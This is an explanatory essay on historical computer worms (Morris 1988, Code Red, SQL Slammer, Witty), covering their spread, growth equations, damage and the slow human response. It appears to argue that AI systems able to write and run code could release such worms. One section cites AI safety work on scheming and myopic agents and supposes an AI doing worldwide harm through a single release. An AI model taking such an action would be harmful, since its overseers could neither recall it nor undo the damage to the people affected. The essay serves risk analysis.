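# Computer worms as single releases with worldwide effects, and what they imply for AI systems that write and run code

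## How a worm spreads, and why one release is enough

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by copying itself, without its author breaking into each machine. Someone releases it by starting it on one machine or a few, and the copies then keep spreading on their own. Worms first drew wide notice in 1988 with the Morris worm. SQL Slammer followed in 2003, and in 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya did damage in many countries. People wrote and released all of these, but AI systems can now write and run code too. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the nonprofit research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest part of writing a worm. They estimate that the extra damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars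 a year.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces the word "worm" to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which programs called tapeworms live inside computers and spread to other machines. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a computing laboratory, borrowed the name for programs they described in 1982. These programs moved between machines doing useful work and didn't break into any of them. So after 1988 some people objected to calling the Morris program a worm, because they considered it destructive and worms harmless. Spafford replied that intent and effect are often hard to judge, and that the name should depend on how a program spreads. By that definition, a program can be a worm whether or not its author meant any harm.

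### Worms, viruses and attacks that a person steers

Spafford defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until its host program runs. A worm runs independently. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), published by the US government's standards agency, NIST, similarly describes a worm as self-contained and as usually executing without any action by the user. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) notes that viruses tend to spread more slowly because they generally depend on somebody opening a file or starting a program.

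Many early worms arrived as email attachments and did nothing until the recipient opened them. Most specialists still call them worms, although they would fail a strict reading of the 1996 definition that TechTarget's *computer worm* entry quotes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, under which worms spread "with no human intervention after they are started." What a single release can do depends on whether the author has to do anything more, and little on whether a victim has to click on something.

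In an attack that a person steers, the operator chooses a target, gets in, looks around and decides what to do next. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the usual tools, such as backdoors, which are programs that listen for commands on a machine, and intrusions in which the attackers watch one organization for weeks, months or even years. Such an attack loses its direction if the operator is arrested or gives up. A worm doesn't need its author to direct it, although it can make a later steered attack easier. Code Red II, a worm of August 2001, left a backdoor on the machines it infected that let anyone with a web browser send them commands.

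### Flaws, exploits and patches

A worm needs a way into a machine. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do something they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. Halstead and Righetti note that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills. The exploits most useful to a worm allow remote code execution, which means the attacker can run a program on a machine they have never touched, without the user's knowledge.

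A patch is a software update that fixes a security flaw, and a machine without it is unpatched. A flaw the vendor does not yet know about is a zero-day, and no patch for it can exist. Once the vendor learns of the flaw, it takes time to release a patch and more time for people to install it. Worms have done much of their spreading after a patch was available but before people installed it. Weaver and colleagues observed in 2003 that worms which search for machines by trying addresses had so far used only flaws that were known and largely patched, or flaws present on very few machines. For example, the security firm eEye published the flaw used by Code Red, the first big worm of 2001, on June 18, and the first version of the worm appeared on July 13.

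A worm's vulnerable population is all the machines it can infect, which can be far fewer than the machines running the software it attacks. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server program, then installed on an estimated 10 million machines, and infected about 360,000. Weaver and colleagues think those 360,000 may have been essentially every vulnerable server that the worm could reach from the public Internet.

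### The steps of a worm's life

Once released, a worm has to find targets. Some worms try random network addresses. Others search the infected machine's files for the names of machines it already communicates with. The Morris worm did this, at a time when so few Internet addresses were in use that random guesses would rarely have found a machine.

The worm then enters the target through an exploit or with the unwitting help of a user. Weaver and colleagues rank worms at this stage by what starts the new copy running, because this strongly affects how fast they spread. The slowest rely on persuading a person to open something. Others wait until the user restarts the machine or logs in, or until a scheduled job runs. The fastest attack a service that is always on, and start within moments of reaching it. The worm then copies itself across, and the new copy begins its own search for targets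 while the old one continues searching.

The last, optional step is the payload, the part of a worm that does something to the infected machine besides spreading, such as encrypting files. Weaver and colleagues report that by far the most common case was a payload that was missing or did not work. They explain that a bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm from spreading, while a bug in the payload doesn't affect its spread. Even a worm with no payload can do harm through the traffic it generates and the load it puts on machines.

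A worm needs its author only for the release. Everything after that follows from code that is already in place, even stopping. Code Red contained an instruction to stop, and it turned itself off at midnight Universal Time on the day of its main outbreak. But some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept the worm alive, so it spread again when its internal calendar allowed it to restart on August 1. It was still returning every month when *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) was published. An author can keep some control, for instance by building in a channel for updates, but the worm can spread without it.

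### The growth equation

The same paper contains a simple model of how fast the copies multiply. Call the size of the vulnerable population N, and let a be the share of it that the worm has infected at time t, so that N·a machines are infected. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the very start, when hardly any others have the worm. Later on, some of its attempts land on machines that already have a copy, and only the fraction 1 − a of them still count. In a short interval dt the number of new infections is therefore

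N·da = (N·a) · K·(1 − a) · dt

and dividing both sides by N and by dt gives

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, long used to study epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines.

Early in an outbreak, a is close to zero, so 1 − a is close to one and the equation reduces to da/dt ≈ K·a. The number of infected machines then grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / K hours (ln 2 is about 0.69). As a rises, the factor 1 − a shrinks and growth falls below the exponential rate. New infections per hour peak when half the vulnerable machines are infected. After that, copies of the worm increasingly reach machines that are already infected, so the curve levels off even if nobody has tried to stop the worm.

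Suppose a worm can infect 100,000 machines, K is 2 per hour, and the author releases it on one machine. The doubling time is 0.69 / 2 hours, or about 21 minutes.

| Hours after release | Infected machines (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,900 |
| 5 | 18,000 |
| 6 | 62,000 |
| 7 | 92,000 |
| 8 | 99,000 |

Seven machines are infected after the first hour, rather than three, because each new copy begins searching at once. At three hours the worm has infected 0.4 percent of the vulnerable machines, which an administrator could easily miss, and at six hours it has infected 62 percent. Without the 1 − a term, growth would be exponential and the figure at hour six would be above 160,000, more than the number of vulnerable machines. A larger number of vulnerable machines offers little protection, because with a million of them and the same K, the worm would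 need only about 70 minutes longer to reach half.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the outbreak of July 19, 2001, and got K = 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. The figure is rough because it rests on hourly counts of incoming probes at a single site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. For the August 1 outbreak they got K = 0.7, a doubling time of about an hour. The code was the same both times, and they inferred that less than 40 percent of the vulnerable machines remained because owners had fixed the rest. In the equation, as they note, the speed of an outbreak depends only on K and not on the number of machines. But for a worm that guesses addresses, K itself depends on how many machines are vulnerable.

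The model assumes that nobody patches a machine or switches one off during the outbreak, that infected machines stay infected and all work equally fast, and that the worm picks its targets at random. Staniford and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation, and say that a worm that targets nearby addresses more often, such as Code Red II, is much harder to model.

Not every release leads to exponential growth. The July 13 version of Code Red had a bug that made all its copies try the same sequences of addresses, so it spread linearly and never infected many machines. The July 19 version was almost the same program with that bug fixed, and it reached nearly every vulnerable server on the Internet within the day. Each version needed only one release to start, and a small programming error accounted for most of the difference in how they spread.

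### Disruption and permanent loss

The growth equation gives the number of infected machines, not what happens to them. A worm can have worldwide effects that are reversible, so showing that its effects are irreversible requires separate evidence.

NIST's glossary defines *disruption* as an unplanned event that leaves an information system inoperable for a length of time, with examples ranging from a minor power cut to the destruction of equipment. That definition is too broad for judging the harm a worm causes. In a narrower sense, disruption is harm that ends when people clean, restart or restore the machines, though they do not get back the time they lost. Permanent loss is harm that no later effort can undo, such as the loss of data with no surviving copy or the exposure of a secret.

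Whether a worm's damage can be undone often depends on the victim's preparations. Souppaya and Scarfone describe recovery as restoring both the function and the data of infected machines, if necessary by rebuilding them from scratch or from known good backups. If a payload wipes a firm's disks, the firm can restore its records from such backups with some days of work, but without them the records are lost. Encrypted files are harder to classify, because the data still exists but is useless until the owner obtains the key or finds another copy. Backups can't undo the publication of a secret.

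The damage also depends on the kind of worm. Halstead and Righetti separate data-damaging worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of systems, from worms that do harm only by flooding networks with traffic. They judge that the flooding kind is less likely to cause lasting damage and is probably quicker and easier to recover from. A destructive worm that reached a single laptop might therefore do more lasting damage, such as erasing the only copy of someone's thesis, than a worm without a payload that passed through a million machines.

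### How far ahead an actor looks

In AI research, an episode is one bounded run of an AI system, from receiving a task to finishing it. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gives a game of chess and a single interaction with a user as natural examples. Carlsmith warns that the period over which training actually pushes a system to optimize results may be longer than what developers call an episode, and that a system trained only on short-run results can still end up with longer-term goals.

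A short-horizon agent, called myopic in the research literature, is an AI system whose goals concern only the current step or episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use a strict version in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, teaches it to choose actions for the sum of present and expected future rewards, while myopic optimization counts only the reward for the next action. Training then gives the system no incentive to prepare now for a reward several steps later, which appeals to people who worry about AI systems carrying out long plans that nobody can understand. Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that each step must be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm on its own. Abram Demski had raised a similar concern in a comment on evhub's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), saying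 that a system whose goals concern only the next second might still use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped in the second half.

Releasing a worm is a single step that can fit inside a single episode. The growth equation has no term for what the author wanted or foresaw, or for whether the author is still paying attention an hour later. If all the harm follows from one act, it may not matter how far ahead the actor looks.

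## The Morris worm, 1988: an experiment its author could not call back

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines. The worm contained no code designed to damage them. By the next morning it had stalled computers at universities, military sites and research laboratories across the United States, and Morris had tried, through a friend, to tell people how to stop it.

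According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld Morris's conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. Not everyone accepts that it was an experiment. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford noted that Morris had never publicly explained the release, and called the full motive a mystery.

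### From release to removal

Accounts differ on where the worm started. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes logs at Cornell that record a launch or a test just before 5:02 p.m. Eastern time, with a second Cornell machine infected at 5:04. The court found that Morris released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. These accounts could both be true if the Cornell run was a final test, which Spafford does not rule out.

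The worm could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines running versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. Spafford later credited the variety of operating systems in use with limiting the worm to at most a tenth of the Internet. The worm got in through flaws in sendmail, a program that handles email, and finger, a service for looking up information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Some sites reported that it quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Several people had reported the sendmail flaw to Berkeley years before, and some sites had already fixed it.

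The worm reached Stanford by about 9 p.m. Some recorded times are unreliable. Spafford says it arrived at the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30, but Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, gives 6:24 Pacific time, or 9:24 Eastern, which would mean the worm took about four hours to cross the country, not ninety minutes. Staff at Berkeley spotted it soon after 10 p.m. because one of their machines was unusually busy. By midnight it had also reached Princeton, Dartmouth, the University of Utah and an Army research laboratory, and at 12:21 a.m. Princeton's main machine crashed.

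At 5:54 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail. At 7:30, Spafford, at Purdue University, found machines so overloaded by the worm that he could not read his mail, which included Bostic's warning. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 11:30, the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the research and military networks. That afternoon, Purdue staff saw the worm return to machines that already had the sendmail patch, because it was now entering by other routes. Berkeley posted a fix for finger that night.

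By Friday morning, groups at MIT and Berkeley had each reconstructed readable source code from captured copies. By Tuesday, November 8, most machines were back on the network and traffic was close to normal, though a few sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks. Monitors recorded the last infection attempt in early December.

### One time in seven

Morris did not want several copies on one machine, because they would slow it down and reveal the worm. Each new copy therefore checked whether another was already running, and if it found one, one of the two was supposed to quit. But an administrator could defeat the worm by faking the sign of an existing copy, so Morris had the worm carry on regardless one time in seven. The court says the worm duplicated itself on every seventh positive answer. Spafford, working from the recovered code, describes a one-in-seven chance that a copy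 would skip the check permanently and become "immortal." Over many infections, the two have much the same effect.

The rule would have done little harm if copies of the worm had rarely reached each machine. If one copy arrived each day and one in seven stayed, a machine would gain about one extra copy a week, which a weekly restart would clear from memory. But one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from Cornell, or about 30 an hour. If every attempt had delivered a copy, an extra one would have stayed about every 14 minutes.

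| Hours | Copies that arrive | Copies that stay (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 9 |
| 4 | 120 | 17 |
| 7.5 | 225 | 32 |

With 32 copies all guessing passwords at once, any other program gets about 3 percent of the processor.

The rate of arrival also rises, because each extra copy sends out more copies. In the growth equation, attempts on infected machines add nothing, but here a seventh of them added a copy. If each copy delivers s copies an hour to machines that already have the worm, the total grows by s/7 per existing copy per hour and doubles every 7 ln 2 / s hours. For s = 7 that is about 42 minutes. This is a simplification, because for up to twelve hours a copy did not retry machines it had already infected, but each new copy started its own list of machines to skip. A rule of one in seventy would have made the pile-up ten times slower but would not have stopped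 it.

Seeley's log from the main computer science machine at Utah records one such pile-up. The load average, the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who was looking after it, then killed all the copies he found. Within 21 minutes reinfection had pushed the load to 27, and Forys shut the machine down. Half an hour after that the load was 37, although he was still killing copies, because infected neighboring machines kept reinfecting it.

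That is faster than in the worked example. The one-in-seven rule was probably not the only cause, although Spafford considers it the main one. A copy marked to quit first spent a good while guessing passwords. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing faults in the check. If several copies arrived within seconds of each other, or if the machine was slow to respond, the check could fail and leave the copies running. The check therefore became less effective as a machine became more overloaded. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, writes that a hundred or more copies could run on one machine. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, inferred from the carelessness of the code that its author had tested it little or not at all.

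The same error exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis think people noticed it, and fought back, because of the load it caused. A version with a working check might have spread more quietly and lasted longer.

### Damage, numbers and cost

The worm disrupted the machines it entered by using up computing time, but did very little else to them. It deleted no files except its own, changed no existing ones, and did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone. None of the analysts who took the code apart reported any lost data.

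It is hard to judge how close the worm came to doing more harm. Spafford's first analysis concluded that the program was benign in intent, provided that only one version was in circulation. He later acknowledged that the lack of damage might have been an accident. The worm's code for fetching its files had room for twenty but used only three, which led some people to suspect that Morris planned a larger version, though twenty may simply have been a convenient limit. The MIT group kept its reconstructed source code private because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and recompiled it.

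The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a television interview. According to the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, a Boston news crew came to MIT on Thursday night and interviewed James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who ran the institute's information systems and network. They said that the Internet had 60,000 machines and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10 percent was "a pure guess." Some reporters explained that applying it to all 60,000 machines gave a possible total of 6,000, but many wrote that the worm had infected at least 6,000.

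Other estimates are lower or vaguer. Spafford first put the share at less than 5 percent of machines, which would be under 3,000, and in 2003 gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Seeley wrote of "hundreds or thousands." Paul Flaherty of Stanford said the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, which numbered about 2,500. If that is right, Stanford alone had more than 1,200 infections, which suggests a total in the upper part of the range. A few thousand seems a fair estimate, with 6,000 near the top of the plausible range.

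The cost is much less certain. The court cites estimates of $200 to more than $53,000 per site for dealing with the worm. Virus Bulletin's 1990 news item *Morris Sentenced* gives two estimates of the total: $96 million from John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association and $200,000 from Spafford. Cornell's commission of inquiry called McAfee's number "grossly exaggerated and self-serving," and the magazine thought most informed observers accepted Spafford's. Even if the worm infected 6,000 machines, McAfee's figure works out at $16,000 each, which is a lot for a few days' disruption. But Spafford's looks low, since four sites at the top of the court's range would exceed it.

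### The warning that arrived too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was copying itself far faster than expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, about ten hours after the release, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list read by network specialists. It warned that a virus might be loose on the Internet and gave three steps for stopping it. One step dealt with the flaw in finger, which Eichin and Rochlis believe nobody fighting the worm had yet identified.

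The message went through a mail gateway that was out of service. The court blamed a clogged network, but Seeley reports that the gateway's operators had shut it down to combat the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce from the message show nearly 47 hours, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days." The message left the gateway at about 2:20 a.m. on Saturday, some nine hours after Berkeley had posted its final set of patches.

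Prompt delivery of Sudduth's warning could have made a difference. Berkeley's fix for finger did not go out until almost nineteen hours after he posted it, and administrators spent much of that time patching sendmail and watching the worm come back. Other warnings were also delayed. The one Spafford sent from Purdue at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Many sites had responded to the worm by turning off their mail, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake because it cut them off from instructions and left the worm other ways in. Disconnecting from the network did stop the worm, but it also cut sites off from everyone working on a cure.

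About 50 people met on November 8 to review the attack. The agenda in *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack* lists speakers from Harvard, Berkeley, MIT and several government and military laboratories. The group concluded that the quick recovery was due almost entirely to Unix experts who happened to know one another, and recommended a permanent crisis center. No one acted on the recommendation until someone broke into a machine on the military network on November 29. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first organization of its kind, to coordinate the response to emergencies on the research and military networks.

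A response team can get instructions to administrators sooner, but it could not have given Morris control of the worm. Spafford found nothing in the code to halt its spread, and Orman notes that the worm had no point of control and no way to track its progress. One routine appears to have been meant to send a signal to a machine at Berkeley after about one infection in fifteen, but a programming error kept it from ever working, and it may only have been a decoy.

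Morris meant to release the worm and have it spread. Spafford argues that the command needed to start it was too elaborate for an accident, and that the worm took steps to avoid identification and capture. The overload, however, was a mistake. It defeated the aim of staying unnoticed, and the court traced it to a wrong estimate of how often machines would encounter the worm. By the time Morris discovered the mistake, the copies were running on other people's computers, and he could only ask those people to remove them.

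## SQL Slammer, 2003, and Witty, 2004: spread faster than people can respond

Administrators fought the Morris worm through the night while it was still spreading, but SQL Slammer, released fourteen years later, had infected most of the machines it could reach before anyone could act. It started just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003, about half past midnight on the US East Coast. It attacked SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program, and a smaller version bundled with other products, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the previous July. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and concluded that the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

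Slammer had no payload, but Witty, released in March 2004, carried one that overwrote parts of the disks of about 12,000 machines running one firm's security products. Witty still infected most of its targets in about 45 minutes, even though it was damaging the machines it spread from.

### Measuring the outbreak

Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed Slammer's spread from network telescopes, which are blocks of Internet addresses that few or no real machines use, so nearly all the traffic arriving there is unsolicited. Slammer picked its targets at random, so a block holding a thousandth of all addresses should receive about a thousandth of the worm's scans (a scan is one attempt on one address). Multiplying the scan rate in that block by a thousand gives the rate for the whole Internet. The team's telescopes effectively covered one address in 16,384, or about 262,000 addresses, which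 was enough to follow the worm's growth but not to find the machine where it started.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary report, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. The best data on the early spread came from the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet sent to an otherwise unused network. A fault interrupted that log about two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, and the other records were too coarse to show changes over a few seconds. Using all these records, the report puts the peak at more than 55 million scans a second, about three minutes after the start.

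In the first half hour, the monitors recorded 74,856 distinct addresses sending out the worm, 43 percent of them in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea. This count of infected machines is a minimum, because errors in the worm's random address generator limited each copy to part of the address space, and many copies never tried an address that the team was monitoring.

The monitors could not show when each machine caught the worm either, so the figure of 90 percent in ten minutes is an inference from how much of the address space the worm had covered by then. The inference seems safe. Slammer chose its targets from 2^32 Internet addresses, about 4.3 billion, so 55 million scans a second amount to one scan per address every 78 seconds. If the scans were random and all of them arrived, they would reach 90 percent of addresses in about three minutes. The preliminary report gives a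 little over ten minutes for the same coverage, which leaves room for duplicated scans and for packets lost on overloaded links.

### One packet and no reply

The Code Red worm of July 2001 also tried random addresses, and it infected far more machines than Slammer did. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected machines in just under fourteen hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. Slammer spread about a hundred times faster, mainly because it didn't have to wait for replies from the machines it contacted, as Code Red did.

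Code Red had to open a connection to a web server before it could attack. It sent a request and waited for a reply before sending the rest of itself, about 4,000 bytes. Most of the random addresses it tried belonged to no machine that would answer, so it spent most of its time waiting. It ran a hundred attempts in parallel to compensate, but Moore, Shannon and claffy still observed only about 11 probes a second from each infected machine. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues put the rate at about 6 in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*.

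The flaw in Microsoft's database program allowed a much shorter exchange. The entire worm, including the exploit, fitted into one 404-byte packet, and any vulnerable machine that received the packet was infected. The sender could send the next packet without checking whether a machine had received the last one, so only the capacity of its Internet connection limited its speed. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues calculate that a one-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 280 scans a second, and a 100-megabit connection about 28,000. The highest rate they observed from a single machine was 26,000 scans a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

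Database servers often had fast connections, which helped the worm spread quickly. But the researchers warned against treating the speed as unique to this flaw, and expected that other small worms could spread at similar speeds.

### The growth equation applied to Slammer

In the growth equation, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives K = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second, which is roughly five new infections per copy per minute. For a worm that picks addresses at random, K also equals the number of scans each copy sends per second, r, times the chance that a scan lands on a vulnerable machine:

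K = r · N / 2^32

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) uses this relation to compare worms. With N = 75,000, about one address in 57,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so a K of 0.08 requires roughly 4,700 scans a second from each copy. That is close to the measured average of 4,000. The 4,700 figure is based on how quickly the total traffic grew, while the 4,000 figure is based on how much each machine sent.

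If the worm started on one machine and nothing slowed it, the equation gives the following course.

| Time after release | Infected machines (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 130 |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| 2 minutes | 14,000 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 55,000 |
| 3 minutes | 73,000 |

Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that is about two minutes and 16 seconds. Growth slows as the worm runs out of targets, so the equation gives about two minutes and 45 seconds for 90 percent infection.

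The published doubling time of about 8.5 seconds may be too long. The preliminary report equates it with 7 new infections per copy per minute, but a seventh of a minute is the average time one copy needs to infect one new machine (1/K, where K is the infection rate per copy). The total doubles sooner because the new copies start infecting machines too. At 7 per minute, it would double about every 6 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* fits a curve to data from DShield, a network of intrusion monitors, with K at 6.7 per minute, which also suggests a doubling time of about 6 seconds.

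Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes seems to contain the same error. If 37 minutes is actually 1/K, then K is 1.6 per hour, close to the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the same outbreak. The true doubling time would then be about 25 minutes.

Faster doubling for Slammer would imply more vulnerable machines. If K is 7 per minute and each copy sends 4,000 scans a second, the vulnerable population is about 125,000. Moore, Paxson and colleagues said the real number might be considerably more than 75,000, but 125,000 is above the range of 75,000 to 100,000 that two of them gave a year later. If the figures of 4,000 scans and 75,000 machines are right instead, the doubling time is about 10 seconds. Sixteen doublings take about a minute and a half at the faster rate and just under three minutes at the slower one. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because both are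 too short for a system administrator to respond on a Friday night.

### Where congestion broke the model

The equation assumes that every infected machine keeps scanning at the same rate. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,700 scans a second, the total would have been about 350 million a second. The measured peak was 55 million, or about 730 per machine.

The worm's growth slowed because networks could not carry more of its traffic. Infected machines at the same site share a connection, so once that connection is full, another infection adds hardly any scans. Some networks shut down under the load. According to Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, the model fits roughly the first 40 seconds of recorded growth, and local connections began to fill up within a minute. In the DShield data, the fitted curve climbs toward about 2,050 probes in each two-second sample, but the recorded rate abruptly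 levels off at around half that or less.

Congestion delayed the last part of the spread by some minutes but did not save many machines, because the worm was already scanning fast enough to try nearly every address. Johannes Ullrich, who ran DShield, told the Associated Press in *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions* that "within one minute, the game was over." The infections took longer than a minute, but monitors recorded exponential growth for about that long before the connections filled up.

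### The response

Within an hour, many sites had begun to block the worm's packets. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues date the substantial response to two or three hours after the release. The blocking relieved the networks, but it began long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Berkeley Lab's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003) praises the lab's staff for containing the problem within two hours of discovering it. That was fast by the standards of that night, but many times longer than the worm took to spread.

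Information also traveled slowly. At 4:04 a.m. Central time, four and a half hours after the release, Kyle (2003), at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, told a security mailing list that two infected machines had filled the memory of the site's firewall. Kyle wrongly suspected that the worm was coming in through Microsoft's web server. By 2003, CERT, the response team set up after the Morris worm, had a hotline and an established mailing list, but it did not send out *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) until 12:01 p.m. Eastern time, about eleven and a half hours after the release.

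### What Slammer disrupted

Moore, Paxson and colleagues list canceled flights, failed cash machines and "interference with elections" among the consequences, but give no details of the elections. The other effects appear in many later accounts, some of which repeat the list. Dacey (2003) testified to Congress in April for the US government's audit office. That testimony, *Information Security*, takes the flights and cash machines from the researchers' preliminary study, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Statements from the affected organizations are better evidence.

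Bank of America confirmed that customers at a majority of its 13,000 cash machines could not complete transactions, according to a Reuters report that Smith (2003) forwarded to a mailing list the same day. A bank spokeswoman told ATM Marketplace, in *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003), that many of the machines, if not most, were working again by mid-afternoon, and that the network would recover by the end of the day. The worm did not have to infect the cash machines to disrupt them. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, told Bridis (2003), in *Internet Attack's Disruptions More Serious Than Many Thought Possible*, that early reports suggested the banks' private networks overlapped with parts of the public Internet.

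The canceled flights were on Continental Airlines. A company spokesman said the worm had overwhelmed the airline's online ticketing and check-in kiosks, causing delays and cancellations, according to a press report circulated on the mailing list Information Security News. The kiosks were back by mid-afternoon on Saturday, but the website was down for most of Sunday, and callers to the reservations line waited more than 140 minutes. The spokesman did not say how many flights the airline had canceled.

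Accounts differ on how badly the worm disrupted the emergency call center. In September, Dacey told Congress that the worm had "reportedly shut down" a 911 center. According to the Associated Press, dispatchers outside Seattle used paper and pencil for hours. Their center served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. Moore, Paxson and colleagues describe a failure of the data-entry terminals in Bellevue, Washington. The last two accounts agree and suggest that dispatchers kept working by a slower method, and neither mentions an unanswered emergency call.

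The best-documented case is the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) reported that the worm's traffic overloaded the site's network. By 4:50 p.m. on Saturday, the safety parameter display, which shows operators the condition of the reactor, had failed. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. the plant process computer had also failed, and it was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The commission did not consider the event significant, because the control and protection systems kept working. The plant had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head. OODA Loop (2003) notes that the display also had an analog backup that the worm could not affect.

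Slammer's speed explains why nobody could stop the outbreak, but not why the plant was still losing computers late on Saturday afternoon, more than sixteen hours after the release. Davis-Besse's corporate firewall blocked the kind of traffic the worm used, but a consultant whose server was infected had a separate line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The engineers responsible for the plant computers did not know that a patch existed.

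According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues, most of the disruption came from inside the affected sites. A few infected machines sending at full speed could fill a site's connection or crash its network equipment, cutting off service for everyone else there. The large networks that carry traffic between providers mostly stayed up, despite several reports of trouble.

### Removing the worm

Slammer was easy to remove because it ran only in memory and wrote nothing to disk. At 07:50 UTC, less than two and a half hours after the release, Stewart (2003), in *SQL Server Worm?*, told a mailing list for network operators that an infected server appeared to have no new files and had stopped flooding the network after a restart. The Australian response team AusCERT passed on official British advice to download the patch first, then restart and apply it. At Davis-Besse, staff shut the server down, cut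 it off from the network, patched it and reconnected it.

The order of those steps mattered because, at the peak, a scan reached each address about every 78 seconds. An unpatched machine that went straight back onto the open Internet could expect to be reinfected almost at once. Code Red, which also existed only in memory, had caused the same problem a year and a half earlier. Moore, Shannon and claffy found that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

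Slammer disrupted services but apparently destroyed no data. Flights were canceled, and Countrywide Financial, then the largest US home-mortgage lender, was still repairing its systems on Monday. But CERT/CC found no payload beyond the code that spread the worm, and none of the accounts above reports lost data.

That outcome depended on what the worm's author chose to put in the packet, since the exploit let the worm run any code it carried. Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far more severe with a malicious payload. They also worried about a quieter worm. If Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, they wrote, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. As with the Morris worm, people could tell something was wrong because of the same overload that did the harm.

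### Witty: a destructive payload on 12,000 machines

The researchers also calculated that a worm scanning at Slammer's rate could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. People had assumed that worms guessing random addresses were no great threat to programs running on that many machines or fewer, because so few guesses would succeed.

The Witty worm did so the next year, with an even smaller population. Internet Security Systems (ISS), an American firm, sold firewalls and intrusion detectors under names such as RealSecure and BlackICE. On March 8, 2004, eEye, which had also published the Code Red flaw, found a flaw in these products. It published the flaw jointly with ISS ten days later, when fixed versions were available. The worm appeared the next day, Friday, March 19, at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time. Its name comes from a joke in its code about inserting a "witty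 message."

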